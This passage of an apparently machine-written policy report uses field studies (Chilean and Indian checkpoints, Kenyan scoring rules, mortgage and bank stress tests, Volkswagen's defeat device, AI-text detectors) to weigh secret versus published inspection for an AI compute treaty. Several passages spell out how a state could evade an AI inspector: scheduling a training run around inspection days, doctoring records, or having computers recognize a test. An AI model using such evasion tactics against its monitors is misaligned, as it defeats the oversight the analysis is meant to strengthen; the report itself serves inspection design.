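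The rotating checkpoints also covered three roads instead of one, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of surprise. The checkpoints moved but kept the same hours. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* reports that daytime accidents rose by nearly 10% in areas with rotating checkpoints, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier. Banerjee and colleagues found that this increase was not statistically significant, but it is a reason to randomize the hour as well as the place.

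Unlike in Chile, more frequent checkpoints tended to reduce accidents more, although the estimates were imprecise. The difference may arise because fish vendors could learn to pass an inspection, while drunk drivers who faced a breathalyzer test mostly learned to take another road. If so, frequent inspection is more likely to backfire when each visit shows something about how the inspector decides.

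### A scoring rule that people could read

Vendors and drivers had to work out the inspector's habits themselves. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight, describes an experiment in Kenya in which the researchers told some participants the decision rule. The experiment imitated lenders that use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones.

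The researchers first measured how costly it was for people to change particular behaviors by offering them randomly chosen payments to do so. Suppose changing a behavior by m units costs a person ½ × k × m², and the researchers pay w per unit. The person gains most by choosing m = w/k, so the researchers can calculate k from the size of the response. With invented numbers, if 2 shillings per unit produces 20 extra text messages but only 4 extra incoming calls, k is 0.1 for texts and 0.5 for calls. If a rule gives both the same weight, people will then game it five times as much through texts as through calls.

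The researchers next built rules that predicted personal characteristics, such as income, from phone use, and paid people according to how the rules classified them. Some rules came from ordinary machine learning. Others relied less on behavior that the measurements had shown was easy to change. When people knew the rule, this second kind predicted better than the ordinary ones.

Of the field studies, this study comes closest to a published inspector, because people could see the machine-learned rule that judged them. It supports the advice from strategic classification to rely on features that are hard to fake. It also shows how to measure the difficulty of gaming, which Hardt and colleagues had to guess for their simulated spammers.

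The method would be harder to use on a state. The Kenyan participants earned money by showing how much they could change, whereas B would gain by pretending that disguise was difficult. A could pay independent teams to disguise staged records, but those teams would know less about B's data centers than B does. The Kenyan rules were also simple formulas based on countable behavior, unlike a large model that reads logs and code.

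### From vendors and polluters to states

Local governments under air monitoring are the most like a state of all these inspected parties. They forecast their own risk of a violation, influence what many firms and residents do, and often operate the monitors used to check their compliance. Violations can also be expensive. The EPA Office of Inspector General cites an estimate that breaching air standards could cost the San Antonio area as much as $36 billion. A vendor's response to a $200 fine is much weaker evidence of how a state would weigh a treaty penalty against a military advantage.

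The results probably apply better to AI developers under domestic law. A regulator can inspect a developer year after year, fine it and change the inspection schedule without its consent, as the Chilean agency could with vendors. A developer that knows when an inspector will visit could also behave well only on that day, as polluters apparently did.

A training run could be fairly easy to schedule around such visits, because developers can save a model's weights, switch the chips to lawful work and resume later. If an inspector came every sixth day and saw only what was running at the time, B could avoid every visit by spreading a 60-day run over 72 days. This would not work against an inspector that reads complete records of past computation, provided that B cannot alter them, because the inspector could choose a day after it had passed, giving B no advance notice. B would instead have to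 make the run look lawful in those records. Of these studies, only the Chilean trial observed people disguising a violation from an inspector who was present.

A treaty may also need stricter compliance. If unpredictable inspections keep 19 more stalls in every 100 from selling hake, more fish may survive, but a treaty can fail if a single forbidden run gets through. Most of the vendors and drivers also acted alone and learned from experience, whereas a state would not.

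All three studies of evasion relied on a second source of information, such as mystery shoppers, satellites or accident reports. Power sensors at B's data centers could give A such a source. If B knew the inspection days in advance, A could compare power use on those days with use on other days, much as Zou compared satellite readings. A regular difference would suggest that B was adapting to the schedule, even if every record the inspector read was lawful.

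## Case histories of published and secret official tests

Large companies are better stand-ins for a state than fish vendors are, because they can employ specialists to study a test and can lobby or sue to have it changed. Three official tests of such companies left detailed public records. The law required one regulator to publish everything about its test of two mortgage companies. The Federal Reserve kept its test of large banks partly secret for years. Volkswagen cheated on the third test, a published laboratory test of car exhaust.

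### The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee US home loans, so they lose money when borrowers default. In 1992, Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base part of their capital requirements on a stress test. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs losses. Each quarter, OFHEO calculated how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of bad conditions, and added 30% for other risks.

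*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, explains that the law required OFHEO to disclose the whole test. OFHEO printed the scenarios, equations and estimated parameters in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The test was therefore the equivalent of a published AI inspector. When it took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero".

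Both companies reported capital well above the test's requirement in all 24 quarters that it applied. In September 2008, the government judged both insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

Frame and colleagues reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had fitted its default model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. At the end of 2007, the model put the two-year default rate at about 0.5%, but the actual rate was about 2%. The researchers had given the model actual house prices and interest rates, so the error can't be explained by a failure to foresee the housing bust.

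Refitting the same model every quarter on the latest seven years of loans cut forecast errors after 2006 by about half. In the older data, borrowers with a down payment under 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO copied the scenario's house prices from one US region between 1984 and 1993, where prices fell by 11% from peak to trough. In the actual bust, national prices fell by almost 18%. The scenario's prices also rose slightly for the first ten quarters, which fall within the years when new loans are most likely to default.

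The law set a separate minimum of 0.45% of the loans that the companies guaranteed. With OFHEO's own scenario, the researchers estimated when losses on these mortgages would first have exceeded that minimum:

| Version of the model | Losses first exceed the minimum | Estimated loss at the time of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7% |
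| Refitted, with more information about borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | 3.7% |

If the last version of the test had used the actual fall in house prices as its scenario, it would have shown a shortfall in 2006, about two years before the takeover. It would still have passed both companies before 2006. The test counted only loans they already held or guaranteed, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

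### Did the companies game it?

Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, a post opposing disclosure of the Federal Reserve's models, gives this failure as an example of gaming. But the passages it quotes from Frame and colleagues suggest instead that mandatory disclosure, legal limits on the scenarios and the companies' political power made the test very hard to change. Frame and colleagues call disclosure only "one potential reason" for the lack of updates, so this explanation is partly conjecture.

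Their data give some reason to doubt that gaming mattered much. Between 2003 and 2007, the test required Freddie Mac to hold less than 2% in capital, while the separate legal minimum required 3% to 4.5%. Freddie Mac would have gained nothing by lowering the test's requirement, because it had to meet the higher one anyway. Fannie Mae may have had more reason to try in 2003, since its corrected accounts showed that its capital had been almost exactly what the test required.

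The model ignored some risks, such as low credit scores and missing proof of income, so the obvious way to game it was to buy loans with those risks. Loans without full documentation did become more common in the companies' portfolios. But when Frame and colleagues added credit scores and documentation to the model, its forecasts did not improve significantly. Adding local unemployment and house prices, which the companies did not control, made much more difference.

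This doesn't rule out gaming, because the companies knew things about their loans that are missing from the researchers' data. But an outdated model, a mild scenario and the decision to ignore new loans are enough to explain the failure.

Distribution shift can make a published AI inspector fail even when nobody is trying to fool it, and publication may slow repairs. OFHEO took almost a decade to agree on the first version of its stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and it made only technical amendments before the companies failed.

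### Partial secrecy at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve introduced annual stress tests of large banks after the 2008 crisis. It writes a scenario for a severe recession and uses 21 models to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters. Since 2020, the result has helped set a capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 13% to 10.5% in the test, and it plans to pay out 0.5% in dividends over a year, its buffer is 3%. A model that underestimates the losses on some type of loan therefore lowers the requirement for banks that hold many of those loans.

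Banks knew a good deal about this test even before the latest reforms. They knew the date of the balance sheet that the Fed would examine, though they received the scenario only after that date, by February 15. From 2019, the Fed also described the structure and main variables of its models and gave loss rates for some hypothetical portfolios, but it kept the full equations and coefficients secret. In September 2025, Fed governor Michael Barr said that banks were "far from uninformed", according to the risk managers' association GARP (2026).

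Partial secrecy may not have stopped banks from preparing for the known date. In 2020, Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that tested banks looked stronger than untested ones in the quarter when a stress test began, and that the difference reversed afterwards. Similarly, in the air-monitor study, pollution fell on days when the monitors ran. Money and Banking recommended random test dates for this reason.

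Banks complained that their requirements were volatile and that they could not check the models behind them. Their supporters also argued that the models and scenarios were themselves rules, because a bank's test result depended so heavily on them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal agencies must publish proposed rules for comment.

On December 23, 2024, the Fed announced that it would seek public comment on its stress-test models and scenarios. Banking and business groups sued the next day, according to a document from the Senate Banking Committee. *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reports that in May 2025 the two sides agreed to pause the case and the Fed agreed to disclose its models. The Fed published them that October and proposed doing so every year.

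### Bowman and Barr

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the case for the reforms. 鲍 quotes her in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, as saying that the reforms would keep the test robust by making it transparent, detailed and sensitive to risk. She added that the public would have more assurance that projected losses and capital requirements reflected the risks banks were taking.

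The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues for publishing the models. Publication gives every bank equal access to the method and lets academics, analysts and banks look for mistakes. It also makes it harder for officials to steer a result and for people to suspect them of doing so. Banks can predict their capital requirements, which should help them plan. The due process argument is strong because the test results can require a bank to hold billions of dollars in extra capital. A state accused of violating a treaty would have at least as good a claim to know why it was accused.

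Barr voted against the proposal. In Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, the objections include the following:

- *Gaming:* banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, or use temporary hedges and other adjustments to look safer in the test.
- *Slower updates:* the models need to change quickly as banks create new products, but each important change will now have to go through public comment.
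- *One-sided comments:* banks will object to anything that raises their requirements and keep quiet about anything that lowers them too far.
- *Model monoculture:* banks will neglect their own risk models and rely on the Fed's, so that many of them may take the same badly measured risks at once.
- *Irreversibility:* if the Fed later decides that disclosure was a mistake, it cannot make the banks forget the models.

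The Fed's proposal lists slower updates and monoculture among the costs of disclosure, and says that banks could more easily arrange their holdings to minimize their requirements. It cites Frame and colleagues, as well as Leitner and Williams's model of a regulator that keeps its estimate secret. It still concludes that the benefits outweigh the costs. Barr objected that the proposal had not tried to estimate how much gaming would reduce capital, which is a serious omission in a comparison of costs and benefits.

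Barr said in the statement that the proposed new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion, or roughly one percentage point, in the 2024 or 2025 test. This figure reflects looser assumptions with banks' behavior unchanged, so it doesn't measure how banks would adapt. The Fed expected changes to the model that projects banks' revenue to offset most of the increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

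An AI inspector is especially likely to receive one-sided comments, because B has every reason to report a false flag and none to report a violation that the inspector missed. If the designers rely on B's comments to improve the model, the false-flag rate will fall and the miss rate may rise. The Fed's own example of useful feedback, Goldman Sachs's successful appeal against its 2024 result, has the same slant, since no bank is likely to complain that its requirement is too low. Academics and other outsiders could correct the balance if enough of them took part, but the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* records only five comments.

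Some evidence about slower updates already exists from February 2026, when the Board voted to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 while it collected comments on the models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) confirms that the 2026 test would mostly use the 2025 models in the meantime. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), Governor Barr called this the stagnation that the earlier dissent had warned about. That seems partly fair, although a delay while a new process starts doesn't show that every later update will be slow. Bowman defended waiting for public feedback before calculating new requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026).

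Public comments seem to have changed the final rules. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* that two new provisions came from those comments.

### The rules of September 2026

The Board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by 6 votes to 1, with Barr opposed. They largely follow the 2025 proposals. The Fed must now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to its models. Under the proposed calendar, the Fed would publish draft scenarios by October 15, final scenarios by February 15 and full model documentation by May 15, according to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025).

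The Fed combined this openness with several protections against gaming. It proposed to test balance sheets from September 30 instead of December 31, so that banks could not rearrange them after seeing the draft scenarios, although the figures would be three months older. Banks with large trading businesses also face a simulated market crash, applied to whatever they held on a date the Fed selects. The Fed proposed to choose that date from a full year instead of a five-month window, which would make it harder for banks to look safe only on the day that counts. Under the final rules, these banks will face two such crashes a year, and the larger loss will count.

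A treaty could copy these measures, for example by requiring B to finalize its records before it learns which tests A has chosen. They work best against temporary disguises. A bank that permanently moves into assets whose risk the models underestimate will look equally safe on every date, and using two crash scenarios will not reveal this if both underestimate the same risk.

From 2028, the final rules also average each bank's results over two years. The Fed expects its changes to reduce the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half, without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone could produce that reduction, because the typical yearly change in a two-year average is half that of single-year results if results in different years are independent. The Fed could therefore have addressed the complaint about volatility without publishing its models, although that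 would not have answered the complaint about due process.

### Early signs of how banks respond

It's too early to tell whether disclosure has increased gaming. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the tested banks' total capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any test since the 2020 reform. The banks then paid record amounts to shareholders, according to 鲍's report.

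Gaming is a poor explanation for these results. The banks' buffers were already frozen, so a better score in 2026 would not have lowered them, and the test mostly used the old models. Barr had also described the proposed scenario as mild by past standards. The large payouts show that banks had spare capital, but not whether any bank had arranged its balance sheet to suit the published models.

The first useful evidence should come from the 2027 test. If Barr is right, tested banks will increasingly hold assets on which the Fed's models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do. The shift should begin after October 2025 and be larger than at similar banks the Fed doesn't test. The Fed already collects detailed data on the tested banks' loans and trading positions, and GARP quotes a pledge to monitor changes in their portfolios closely.

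### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Carmakers show that their cars meet US exhaust limits mainly by running them on rollers in a laboratory, and Europe long relied on the same kind of test. Published regulations specify the car's speed at each moment and the room's temperature. This makes results comparable between cars, but it also lets engineers know exactly how a car will be tested.

In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. Two Volkswagen models emitted between 5 and 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, although both met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, from another maker, stayed near or below the limit for most of its driving, so the problem was not common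 to all diesel engines.

For more than a year after the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems and unusual driving conditions were to blame. It admitted the truth only after US officials refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, the EPA announced that the cars' software recognized the official test from the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the full emission controls during the test and weakened them on the road, where emissions could reach 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had software of this kind.

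Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. According to the statement of facts that it accepted, its engineers had decided that they could not build a diesel engine that both met the US limit and appealed to enough customers, so they designed software to cheat the test. Years later, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that those cars were staying in test mode on the road. They added the steering-wheel signal to help the software tell road driving from a test, and installed the updated software in cars that customers already owned.

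The equipment measured the exhaust correctly. The cars were clean during the test, so more accurate equipment would have made no difference. B could defeat a perfect AI inspector in the same way if its computers could recognize an inspection.

### Testing on the road

Within days of its announcement, the EPA responded by telling carmakers that it might test any car under conditions expected in normal driving. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA office responsible for car emissions, said that the agency would not tell carmakers what the extra tests were.

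Europe had begun work on moving part of its emissions test onto public roads before the scandal, which strengthened the case for the change. The European Commission set up a working group in 2011, after its own researchers found high emissions on the road, and member states approved the first rules in May 2015. From September 2017, new types of car had to complete a drive of 90 to 120 minutes with portable measuring equipment on board.

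The rules for this test are also public. They limit temperature, altitude and driving style, and require a mix of urban, rural and motorway driving. But traffic, weather and route differ each time, so a car's software can't identify the test from a fixed pattern alone. The test resembles the random classifiers described earlier, where the inspected party knows which classifiers are possible but not which one will be drawn.

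The European laboratory limit for new diesels was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. In a 2014 study of 15 modern diesel cars, the ICCT found average road emissions about seven times as high, or roughly 560 milligrams. The official road test at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, and later 1.43 times, or 114. Even the first allowance required a cut of about 70% from the ICCT's average, though critics called both allowances generous.

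Emissions on the road did fall. In results published in 2019, the German motoring club ADAC found that diesels approved under the road test emitted about three-quarters less nitrogen oxides than earlier cars. Both groups were subject to the same 80-milligram limit, so a stricter limit can't explain the improvement. The road test probably caused much of the drop, though Europe introduced a more demanding laboratory test at the same time, and carmakers faced lawsuits, fines and the threat of city bans on diesel cars.

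Manufacturers can still design for the published limits. In July 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software Volkswagen had installed as an update after the emissions scandal contained a prohibited defeat device. Part of the emission control worked fully only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and the court noted that temperatures in much of Europe are often below 15 degrees. Germany's vehicle authority had approved the update, so regulators can also miss a problem when they examine a repair.

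### Comparing the three cases

| Test | What the inspected parties knew | What they did | What the regulator changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The scenarios, equations and parameters | Passed every quarter; gaming unproven | Almost nothing before the companies failed |
| Federal Reserve, before October 2025 | The date, some model details and, later, the scenario | Looked better around the test date | Updated its models and wrote new scenarios |
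| Federal Reserve, since October 2025 | The full models and draft scenarios | Too early to tell | Added public comment, a wider range of dates and a second market crash |
| Volkswagen | The full laboratory procedure | Wrote software that recognized the test | The EPA added undisclosed tests; Europe added road tests |

The evidence of cause is strongest for Volkswagen. Researchers compared the same cars on rollers and on the road, regulators found the software, and the company admitted why its engineers wrote it. This shows that a large company with a lot to lose will cheat a test it can recognize, and can keep doing so for years.

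The case doesn't establish that publishing the test was the main problem. The engineers needed some difference between the test and ordinary driving, and the laboratory had several that secrecy would not have removed. For example, even with a secret speed pattern, the steering wheel of a car on rollers would not have moved. The road test was also public, but it reduced those differences.

The researchers' calculations for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are good evidence that a refitted model would have given an earlier warning, but they can't show whether OFHEO would have refitted a secret model. The Federal Reserve did update its partly secret models, which fits the idea that publication slows repairs. But it was also much more powerful than OFHEO, and it had just seen what an outdated stress test could lead to.

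Secrecy doesn't guarantee a good scenario either. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The bank had grown too recently to be in that year's stress test, but the test's main scenario assumed interest rates would fall, so it would not have tested the bank against rising rates.

These cases also can't show how often published tests lead to cheating. They are famous because two ended in disaster and the third in a lawsuit. Published tests that worked attract little attention, and a test that a company gamed without anyone noticing looks like one that worked.

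## Evidence on how inspection changes honest conduct

An inspector also changes the behavior of parties that, unlike Volkswagen, always meant to comply. Overcompliance means being more cautious than a rule requires, often for fear of being wrongly found in violation. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear being watched or punished for it.

When an honest party holds back because of inspection, the harm depends on what it gives up. If a treaty allows training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations and a developer stops at 8 × 10²⁵, the other side will probably welcome the safety margin. If the developer drops a medical project because its job logs would look odd to the inspector, useful work is lost without advancing the treaty's aims.

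### How much room an honest party needs

Suppose an honest party's measured score follows a bell curve around its true score, with standard deviation s. The party must aim at least 1.64s below the threshold for a flag to keep its chance of a false flag under 5%, or 2.33s below to keep it under 1%. If an inspector's estimates of a run's size have a standard deviation of 10% of the treaty limit, a developer that wants a false-flag chance under 1% must keep its runs below about 77% of the limit, or 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

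That is the margin for one record. If errors are independent, a party that files 5,000 records a year needs a margin of about 4.26s on every record for a 95% chance of no false flags that year.

Not knowing where the flag is makes the margin wider. If the party's uncertainty about the flag also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation t, the two combine into √(s² + t²). In the earlier example, where scores run from 0 to 1 and the flag is at 0.5, let s be 0.05 and t be 0.12. The combined figure is 0.13, which gives these margins:

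| Accepted chance of a false flag | Margin if the flag is known | Margin if it is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.30 |

If honest records are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a party that insists on the 1% level has to change or abandon about 23% of them when it knows the flag and about 60% when it doesn't.

A party that weighs the margin against what it gives up will not keep widening it. Suppose each 0.1 of margin reduces value by 1 unit and a false flag reduces it by 4. With a known flag, the best margin is about 0.08 when s is 0.05 and 0.10 when s is 0.1. It shrinks to 0.05 when s is 0.15 and to zero when s is above 0.16, because caution then does too little to prevent a flag. John Calfee and Richard Craswell showed more generally in the 1980s that an uncertain legal standard can make people either too careful or not careful enough. A party that still finds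 the risk too high may give up the activity.

### Paper mills after a neighbor's fine

In *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2008) tracked two kinds of water pollution, suspended solids and material that uses up oxygen, from 251 large US pulp and paper mills over 168 months between 1990 and 2004. The mills were already well within the law, discharging on average less than 40% of the oxygen-consuming material and about 30% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. Only about 1% of mills were in violation in a typical month.

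Fines were rare and fairly small, with only 39 in the sample and an average of about $32,700. Even so, after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their discharges of oxygen-consuming material by about 6% and of solids by about 8% over the following year. Mills far below their limits also cut back. When Shimshack and Ward reassigned the fines to mills at random, the effect disappeared, so the original result is less likely to be a statistical accident. But states did not time the real fines at random, so something else could still have contributed.

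A mill discharging 40% of its limit still has reason to worry about a fine, because its treatment plant relies on microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, and because equipment breaks down. About half of the violations for oxygen-consuming material came from mills whose median discharge was below half the limit. For this pollutant, mills with a higher risk of an accidental violation also responded more strongly to fines, as the margin calculation predicts. A higher risk of breaching the limit on solids did not have this effect. The extra cuts in solids seem to be partly a side effect of cutting oxygen-consuming material, because the same treatment removes both.

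This is overcompliance of the useful kind, since the rivers got cleaner. The study didn't measure whether the mills also gave up production.

### Banks that retreat from risk

It is harder to say whether the extra caution prompted by bank stress tests was useful. A bank that expects to do badly can pay out less to shareholders or lend less to risky borrowers. The Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?* notes that small businesses may count as riskier borrowers than large ones.

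In *Stress tests and small business lending*, Cortes, Demyanyk and colleagues (2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests moved small-business credit from riskier markets to safer ones and charged more for small loans. The banks mostly raised prices where they had branches and cut lending in risky markets where they had none. This suggests that they first cut lending to the borrowers they were least able to judge.

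In *Where are the Large Banks?* (2017), an earlier draft of their paper, Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues attributed part of the slow recovery in large banks' small-business lending after the 2008 crisis to stress tests. The published version adds that total credit did not fall, apparently because smaller banks took over some of the business. Some borrowers may still have lost out. Doerr (2019) compares counties where stress-tested banks had larger and smaller market shares. Going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that share reduced young firms' share of employment by 0.8 percentage points during the recovery, about a third of the average decline in entrepreneurship since 2007. The drop was larger in industries where founders more often borrow against their homes.

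The tests were supposed to make risky lending less attractive, so this evidence doesn't show that the banks were too cautious. In Leitner and Williams's theory, the harm from secrecy is the loss of sound investments. Measuring that harm here would require knowing how the loans that banks never made would have turned out.

### Reporting too much

Overcompliance can also mean filing unnecessary reports. US banks must report transactions they suspect involve crime. Regulators can fine a bank heavily for failing to file a report, while the law shields it from lawsuits over an unnecessary one, so a bank in doubt has a strong incentive to file.

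The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that raising the fines for failing to report suspicious transactions can leave investigators worse informed, because banks file so many useless reports that the useful ones are hard to find. Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

Banks and other financial firms in the US filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. That figure understates how useful the reports are, because investigators also search them without contacting the bank, and it doesn't show how many reports were excessive.

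Banks may also drop customers. In a survey published in 2018, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risks. Some of those customers may well have been criminals, but a bank can close an account without evidence of a crime.

A treaty would invite the same response if it required B to declare every unusual computing job and punished only omissions. B could then hide a violation among the declarations, as it could among false flags.

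### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), tested whether people then read fewer Wikipedia articles about terrorism, even though reading them is legal. The study counted monthly views of 48 articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terms such as "dirty bomb" on a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

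Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. Monthly views dropped by more than 30% between the two. The drop was just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which had attracted huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza. Monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the disclosures, but afterward they fell by about 26,000 each month.

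Penney also asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Penney took this as a sign of avoidance, but it is below the midpoint of 3.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised the study's careful method but pointed out that it counted only views from desktop computers. A similar study of Google searches had found a drop of 5%.

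The harshest criticism came from a statistician working for the US government, after the Wikimedia Foundation sued over the surveillance and used Penney as an expert. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, raises these objections:

- *Timing:* views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing in April may explain the peak.
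- *Season:* English Wikipedia usually loses readers in the summer, when schools are closed.
- *Phones:* the share of Wikipedia views from mobile devices rose from about 12% to 32% over the period.
- *Later data:* with a rough correction for mobile views, readership in 2015 and 2016 was at or above its earlier level.

If total readership had stayed the same, the move to phones alone would have cut desktop views by about 23%. But that move was gradual, so it explains the downward trend better than the sudden drop. The first two objections cast more doubt on the sudden drop. Some readers may well have stayed away, but the true effect was probably much smaller than 25%. According to Salzberg, even the Google result was no longer statistically significant in one analysis with more controls.

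Natural experiments like this one have the advantage of recording what people did instead of what they said they would do, but they can't exclude the effects of other events in the same month.

### Honest writers and AI-text detectors

The first AI inspector many students meet is a detector that estimates whether a machine wrote their essay. In a 2025 survey of US teachers of grades 6 to 12, 43% used such tools regularly and another 27% had tried them, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) reports that by December 2025, 86% of college students in a RAND survey believed their teachers were checking.

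Some writers are more likely to be falsely flagged than others. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays, but they flagged very few essays by American eighth-graders.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tried to separate writing style from other differences between two groups of writers. They took 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and compared each with its professionally edited version. They counted it as a false positive whenever a detector flagged a manuscript from before ChatGPT as AI-written. Of 13 publicly available detectors, six flagged at least 88% of the unedited manuscripts and four flagged fewer than 1%.

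Editing made false flags less common with some detectors and more common with others. MAGE wrongly flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions, while Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. An honest writer who doesn't know which detector the teacher uses can't tell whether editing a paper will raise or lower the risk of a false flag. The study has no native speakers for comparison, so it doesn't show that non-native writers are wrongly flagged more often. A low false-flag rate also doesn't make a detector good, since a detector that never flags anything has a rate of zero.

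*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a worse imbalance. The detectors often flagged editing that many rules permit, but after a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine-written text, was applied, they caught less than 4% of text labeled as AI-written. Outside the sciences, text with long words and academic vocabulary tended to receive higher detector scores, whereas technical text full of symbols scored lower even when AI had rewritten it. The study used only two commercial detectors and one humanizer, so the 4% figure may not hold for others.

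Some students use simpler words to keep AI detectors from flagging their own writing. In Government Technology's *I Dumbed Down My Essay to Avoid Appearance of AI*, a student describes running an original paper through a checker, which scored it 38% AI, and then replacing words with simpler ones. Jacobs's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* reports that some strong writers tone down their style, study the detectors and even use AI defensively.

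Surveys suggest the worry behind this is widespread. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* reports on a 2026 poll in which about three-quarters of UK students who used AI felt stressed that they might be wrongly accused. Occasional users were more likely than regular users to feel this way. The poll's sponsor, Studiosity, sells study support to universities and has an interest in the subject.

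Older plagiarism software has had a similar effect. The University of Copenhagen's *Half of all students worry about plagiarism detection software* describes a study with 3,424 survey responses and 36 interviews in seven European countries. Many students wrongly believed that the software alone decided what counted as plagiarism, and adapted their writing to it. One Danish undergraduate put 80 to 90 footnotes into a 12-page assignment.

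Self-reports like these are good evidence that the fear exists and of what people do about it, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many honest students write worse as a result, partly because students with a grievance have more reason to speak up.

A randomized trial could answer that, but the nearest one so far is small and addresses a different question. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned 12 of them that a detector would scan the result. The warning made no measurable difference to the text. Both groups copied nearly everything from the chatbot, with average overlap scores of 0.95 for the warned writers and 0.98 for the others, where 1 means an exact copy.

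A separate group of 251 judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach considers this statistically significant, but the test treats the comparisons as independent, although they all come from the same 41 texts. Participants were assigned alternately, not at random, and faced no penalty. Every participant had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show what honest writers do when they work alone. A better trial would warn a random half of a class that writes unaided, then have the quality judged by graders who don't know who was warned.

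Students may also avoid the inspector by dropping the course. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle, a professor who used the AI detector Pangram, reports that an unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week, after hearing the AI policy and how it would be enforced. Reagle suspects that many wanted to be free to misuse AI. Some may have been honest students who feared a false accusation, and we can't tell from the number of dropouts how many left for each reason.

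### Lawful posts under automated moderation

Social media companies use AI inspectors on a far larger scale. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without a human check. Removals rose from about 6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second. Appeals roughly doubled to about 325,000, and YouTube restored about 50% of those videos, up from 25% before. By YouTube's own judgment, about 160,000 removals were mistakes. The true number was probably higher, because most people never appeal.

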